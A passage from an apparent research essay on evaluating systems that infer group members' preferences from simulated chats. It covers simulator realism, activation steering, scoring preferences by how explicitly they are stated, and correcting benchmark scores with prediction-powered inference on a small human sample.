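The simplest remedy is to tell simulated participants to reveal less. *GroupTravelBench* uses a strict rule, under which travellers volunteer no preferences after their opening message. But models often break rules about how to behave, so researchers have to check the transcripts. Researchers also don't know how open to make the participants, because nobody seems to have measured how often members of real groups state their top priority.

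Zhou and colleagues tried better instructions in their customer-service study. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this moved some habits towards people's and others away:

| | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
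| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The simulator's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The average difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people grew from 18 points to 29. This was a small test of one model, but it shows how an instruction can overcorrect.

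Telling every persona in a group to be vague can also make them too uniform. If all four friends on the trip say "I'm not sure about that one" whenever something costs too much, nobody states a preference, but the system being tested can learn what the phrase means once and apply it to everyone, so its accuracy may hardly fall.

Giving participants different rules for expressing their preferences would be better. One friend might state her budget at once, another might complain about the distance when he means the price, and a third might go along with everything. The researcher should assign these rules independently of the preferences, because if only people with money worries are vague, a system can infer those worries from the vagueness. No published test seems to show how much varied rules change a system's accuracy.

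### Mixing model families

Having different models play the four friends should remove habits that belong to one model, such as a favourite phrase, but it can't remove habits that all the models share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries, then compared their answers with real surveys. Zerhoudi found that 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. Models may share conversational habits to a different extent, but Mehri and colleagues also found that most of their 24 simulators behaved alike.

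### Simulators trained on real messages

A model trained on messages that people wrote might not need instructions about how people talk. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu et al.) compared one such model, UserLM-8b, with six prompted simulators. UserLM-8b's pattern of personal disclosures differed from real users' by 22.7 points, while the prompted simulators' patterns differed by 49.6 to 91.5 points. UserLM-8b also came closest to real users in the feedback it gave the chatbot.

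The comparison favours UserLM in two ways. Some of the test conversations came from the collection Microsoft had used to train it, and the software rejected any UserLM message outside a range of 3 to 25 words, which kept its messages short. UserLM also failed to reproduce differences between topics. For example, real people who wanted help with a job application mentioned past clients and co-workers, but UserLM didn't.

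In the customer-service study, UserLM did worse than ordinary models. It scored 62.0 for overall resemblance to people, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o and 92.7 for groups of people compared with one another. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. UserLM probably did worse because Zhou and colleagues gave it a detailed brief to follow, while Liu and colleagues gave it only a sentence about the task. A preference benchmark is more like Zhou and colleagues' study, since each participant has to stick to a profile.

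UserLM was also trained on people's conversations with a chatbot, which may be a poor guide to how friends talk to one another. Researchers could train a simulator on human group chats instead, but they would need to set aside other chats to test it.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Jeong and colleagues tried to change the simulator from the inside. They took the direction for "being the user" that they had found in Qwen 3.5 9B and added it to the model's activations at one layer while it wrote:

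new activation = old activation + α × (length of old activation) × (user direction).

The user direction has length 1, and α sets the strength. In a test where the model wrote a single request without being told to act as a user, an α of 0.3 raised its user-likeness score from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Its score for releasing information gradually rose from 1.86 to 4.12.

The gain was much smaller in whole conversations. When the model played students in maths tutoring, steering raised its similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, almost entirely through writing style. Without steering, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included the student's profile and typical message length scored 3.50. Strong steering also exaggerated the role, raising the share of messages that expressed doubt from 39% to 57% (34% for real students) and the share that contained mistakes from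 13% to 25% (10% for real students).

Strong steering blurred individual profiles, which is a more serious problem for preference benchmarks. When the prompt described a student's writing style, steering lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. If steering weakened a preference profile in the same way, the participant would stop acting on the preferences in the answer key.

A simulator that closely resembles people may still cause different failures than real people do. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared why conversations with real and simulated customers failed, and found that several simulation methods reproduced the causes poorly even though they did well on other measures of realism.

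### Scoring by explicitness

Since none of these changes reliably makes simulated people realistic, researchers should also show how much a score depends on openness. They could do this in three steps:

1. Readers who know the profiles label each preference. It is *stated* if one of the participant's messages names it, *hinted* if no message names it but at least one makes it more likely, and *absent* if no message bears on it.
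2. Other readers, who haven't seen the profiles, try to infer the hinted preferences. This step is needed because people who know the answer tend to see hints everywhere. If the new readers do no better than they would without the chat, the label changes to absent.
3. The researcher scores the tested system separately on each category and reports how many preferences each one contains.

The fourth friend's remark that a hotel is "a bit far out" would probably not count as a hint on its own, but it might when combined with his suggestion to drive instead of flying.

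The table uses invented numbers to show why the split matters. The system in this example is equally accurate within each category on simulated and human chats.

| | System's accuracy | Share of simulated preferences | Share of human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 95% | 75% | 30% |
| Hinted | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Absent | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 84.5% | 60% |

The whole gap of 24.5 points comes from how openly the participants speak. A researcher who knew how often people speak at each level of openness could reweight the simulated results to match and get the correct figure of 60%. This only works if people's hints are as easy to read as simulated ones. If simulated participants all hint in the same way, the system will score higher on their hints than on people's. Comparing its scores on hints in human and simulated chats would measure the effect of this uniformity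 separately.

The absent row is a check on the dialogues. If the system scores higher in that row than it does without any dialogue, the readers may have missed some hints, or one participant's private information may have leaked into another's messages. No published group benchmark seems to report its scores this way.

### Swapping the simulator

Another check is to generate the dialogues again with a different model and see whether the tested systems rank in the same order. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the same agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, point out that simulated behaviour also depends on the prompt, the personas and the environment, so a thorough test would vary these too.

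Making a simulator more open wouldn't affect the ranking of systems if it raised every system's score equally. In Zerhoudi's survey data, 65% of the simulators' shared error was the same in all 12 countries, so it cancelled out when he compared two countries. Some of the error in a preference benchmark may similarly cancel when researchers compare two systems. But openness helps weak systems more than strong ones, so a more open simulator can shrink the better system's lead even if the order stays the same.

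Agreement between simulators is also weak evidence that they are right. Zerhoudi excluded the 20% of country comparisons on which the six models disagreed most. Among the remaining comparisons where the data were conclusive, 54.8% were still wrong by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 63.7% before the exclusion.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents' ranking holds. The human check takes less work for passive inference than for elicitation, because every passive system can read the same recorded human chats, while an assistant that asks questions needs new conversations with people.

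### Correcting the score with a small human sample

Researchers can also use a human sample to correct the score itself. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few real measurements. In each of the paper's applications, confidence intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

Here is an invented example. A system reads the chats of 2,000 simulated participants and identifies the top priority of 85% of them. The researcher then draws another 50 profiles from the same source and has both people and simulated participants play them. The system is right about 60% of the people and 84% of their simulated counterparts, so it does 24 points worse with people. The corrected estimate is

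0.85 + (0.60 − 0.84) = 0.61.

The result is close to the human average of 0.60 because the 50 people supply most of the information. The simulation results show only that these 50 profiles were slightly harder than the other 2,000, with the system scoring 84% on the 50 and 85% on the rest.

The method works only if the 50 profiles are a random sample of the population the benchmark is meant to represent and the researcher hasn't used the same human chats to improve the simulator. The basic version also assumes that the cases are independent. The 24-point gap applies to one tested system and one simulator, so each new combination needs its own correction.

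Applying a correction to a different population also assumes that the error is the same there. Zerhoudi's survey data suggest that this is partly true. He estimated the simulators' error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their answers for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. When he instead subtracted errors estimated on unrelated questions, the average error rose to 24.6 points.

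### When the correction beats the human sample alone

The corrected estimate can be less precise than the plain human average, because the simulated results for the 50 profiles add random variation of their own. If the pairs are independent, its variance is

(σ<sub>H</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>H</sub>σ<sub>S</sub>) / 50 + σ<sub>S</sub>² / 2,000,

where σ<sub>H</sub> and σ<sub>S</sub> are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between the two results in a pair. The variance of the human average is σ<sub>H</sub>² / 50. Ignoring the small last term, the correction is more precise only if

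ρ > σ<sub>S</sub> / (2σ<sub>H</sub>).

For results that are either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy. This gives 0.49 for people and 0.37 for simulated participants, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.37.

That condition is hard to meet. The system fails with 20 of the 50 people and 8 of the 50 simulated participants. Passing the threshold requires at least seven of the eight simulated failures to be on profiles where the system also fails with the person. Chance alone would produce about three such matches. Even if all eight match, the correlation is only 0.53, because the two failure rates are so different.

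The data from the 50 people alone give a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 points. The corrected estimate has an interval of ±17 points if the pairs are uncorrelated and ±12 if all eight failures match, so the simulated cases can't improve the estimate much and can make it worse.

A fitted weight limits the loss. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form of the estimate, which in this example is

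0.60 + *w* × (0.85 − 0.84).

A weight *w* of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulated cases. Any weight that the researcher fixes in advance gives the right answer on average, even if the simulations are biased. The most precise choice is

*w* = ρσ<sub>H</sub> / (σ<sub>S</sub>(1 + 50/2,000)),

which is close to zero when the correlation is weak. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the saving in sample size is roughly the share of the variation in human results that the predictions explain, which here is ρ². A correlation of 0.3 would therefore save about 9% of the sample, or four or five of the 50 people.

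The researcher also has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(*n* − 2), or about 0.14 for 50 pairs, for the gain to outweigh this added error. Reusing the pairs also makes the estimate slightly biased, and its confidence interval tends to be too narrow. A safer version estimates the weight on one half of the pairs, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results, which raises the threshold to about 0.21. Both thresholds are only a rough guide for right-or-wrong results, which aren't normally distributed.

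### Why group members don't count separately

Members of one group aren't independent cases, because one person's message affects what the others reveal. Suppose that the 50 people come from ten groups of five, and that the system's results for two members of the same group have a correlation of 0.3. (This number is also invented.) For estimating average accuracy, the sample is then worth about

50 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 23

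independent people.

Broska and Howes (2026) show the effect of ignoring this in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*. They combined face recognition with human labels to estimate how often Japan's prime minister appeared in 67,062 frames of television news from 2,266 broadcasts. When they treated the frames as independent, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. Intervals that allowed for dependence within each broadcast contained it 93% to 95% of the time in every setting but one.

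Coverage fell to 88% in one case, when about 5% of the broadcasts were labelled in full and the rest were left unlabelled, even though that 5% was more than 100 broadcasts. Chat groups vary less in size than broadcasts, which should help, but ten groups are probably too few for this method.

Spreading the human cases over more groups can reduce error more than improving the predictions. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, studied a vaccination trial in Ghana that assigned whole villages to each treatment. Spreading the same number of human participants over all the villages, instead of concentrating them in 45, would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%. A researcher can't sample one member of a chat without running the whole group, but could run many small groups instead of a few large ones if the benchmark covers small groups.

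### Results with simulated participants

Nobody seems to have used prediction-powered inference to correct a preference benchmark. Researchers have applied it to simulated participants in surveys and experiments, where the gains were small.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated versions of 2,058 people, each based on a large set of that person's survey answers. It measured how well the simulations predicted which people would respond more strongly than others in the same experimental condition. Across 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26, which would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%. In one experiment, the simulations' average effect was fairly close to the human one (0.94 versus 0.76 standard deviations), but the correlation was only 0.003. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* also matched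 the population's preferences much better than any individual's.

Batistoni and colleagues found somewhat larger gains in a Swedish vaccination trial. Predictions from language models made the estimates up to 15% more precise, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the existing 1,657. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination did almost as well. In Ghana, they found no gain distinguishable from zero.

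The Swedish gains depended on using predicted probabilities. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced each probability with a single simulated yes or no, the average gain fell from 10% to 2% for models trained on a pilot sample of the trial. A benchmark that runs each profile through one conversation is noisy for the same reason, because each profile yields a single right or wrong answer. Running each profile through ten simulated conversations and scoring it by the share the system gets right should reduce this noise and raise the correlation with the human results.

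The correlation could also be higher in a preference benchmark than in these studies. Scores can correlate if the system tends to fail on the same profiles with simulated participants as with people, even if a simulated participant behaves differently from the person with the same profile. Some profiles, such as a graduate student who doesn't care about cost, may be hard to infer whoever plays them. But with fifty pairs, an observed correlation of 0.30 could plausibly reflect a true one anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.53, so a researcher should report the plain human average alongside any corrected score.
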